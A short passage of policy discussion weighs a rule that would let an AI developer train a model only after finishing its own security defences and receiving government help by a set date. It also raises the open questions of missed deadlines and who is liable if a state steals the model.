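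A narrower rule could allow the developer to train the model only after it had finished its own defences and the government had provided specified help, which would be due by a fixed date. This would prevent either side from leaving the problem to the other, but a backlog in government vetting might delay the developer. The law would have to specify whether training could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, and who would be liable if a state then stole the model.
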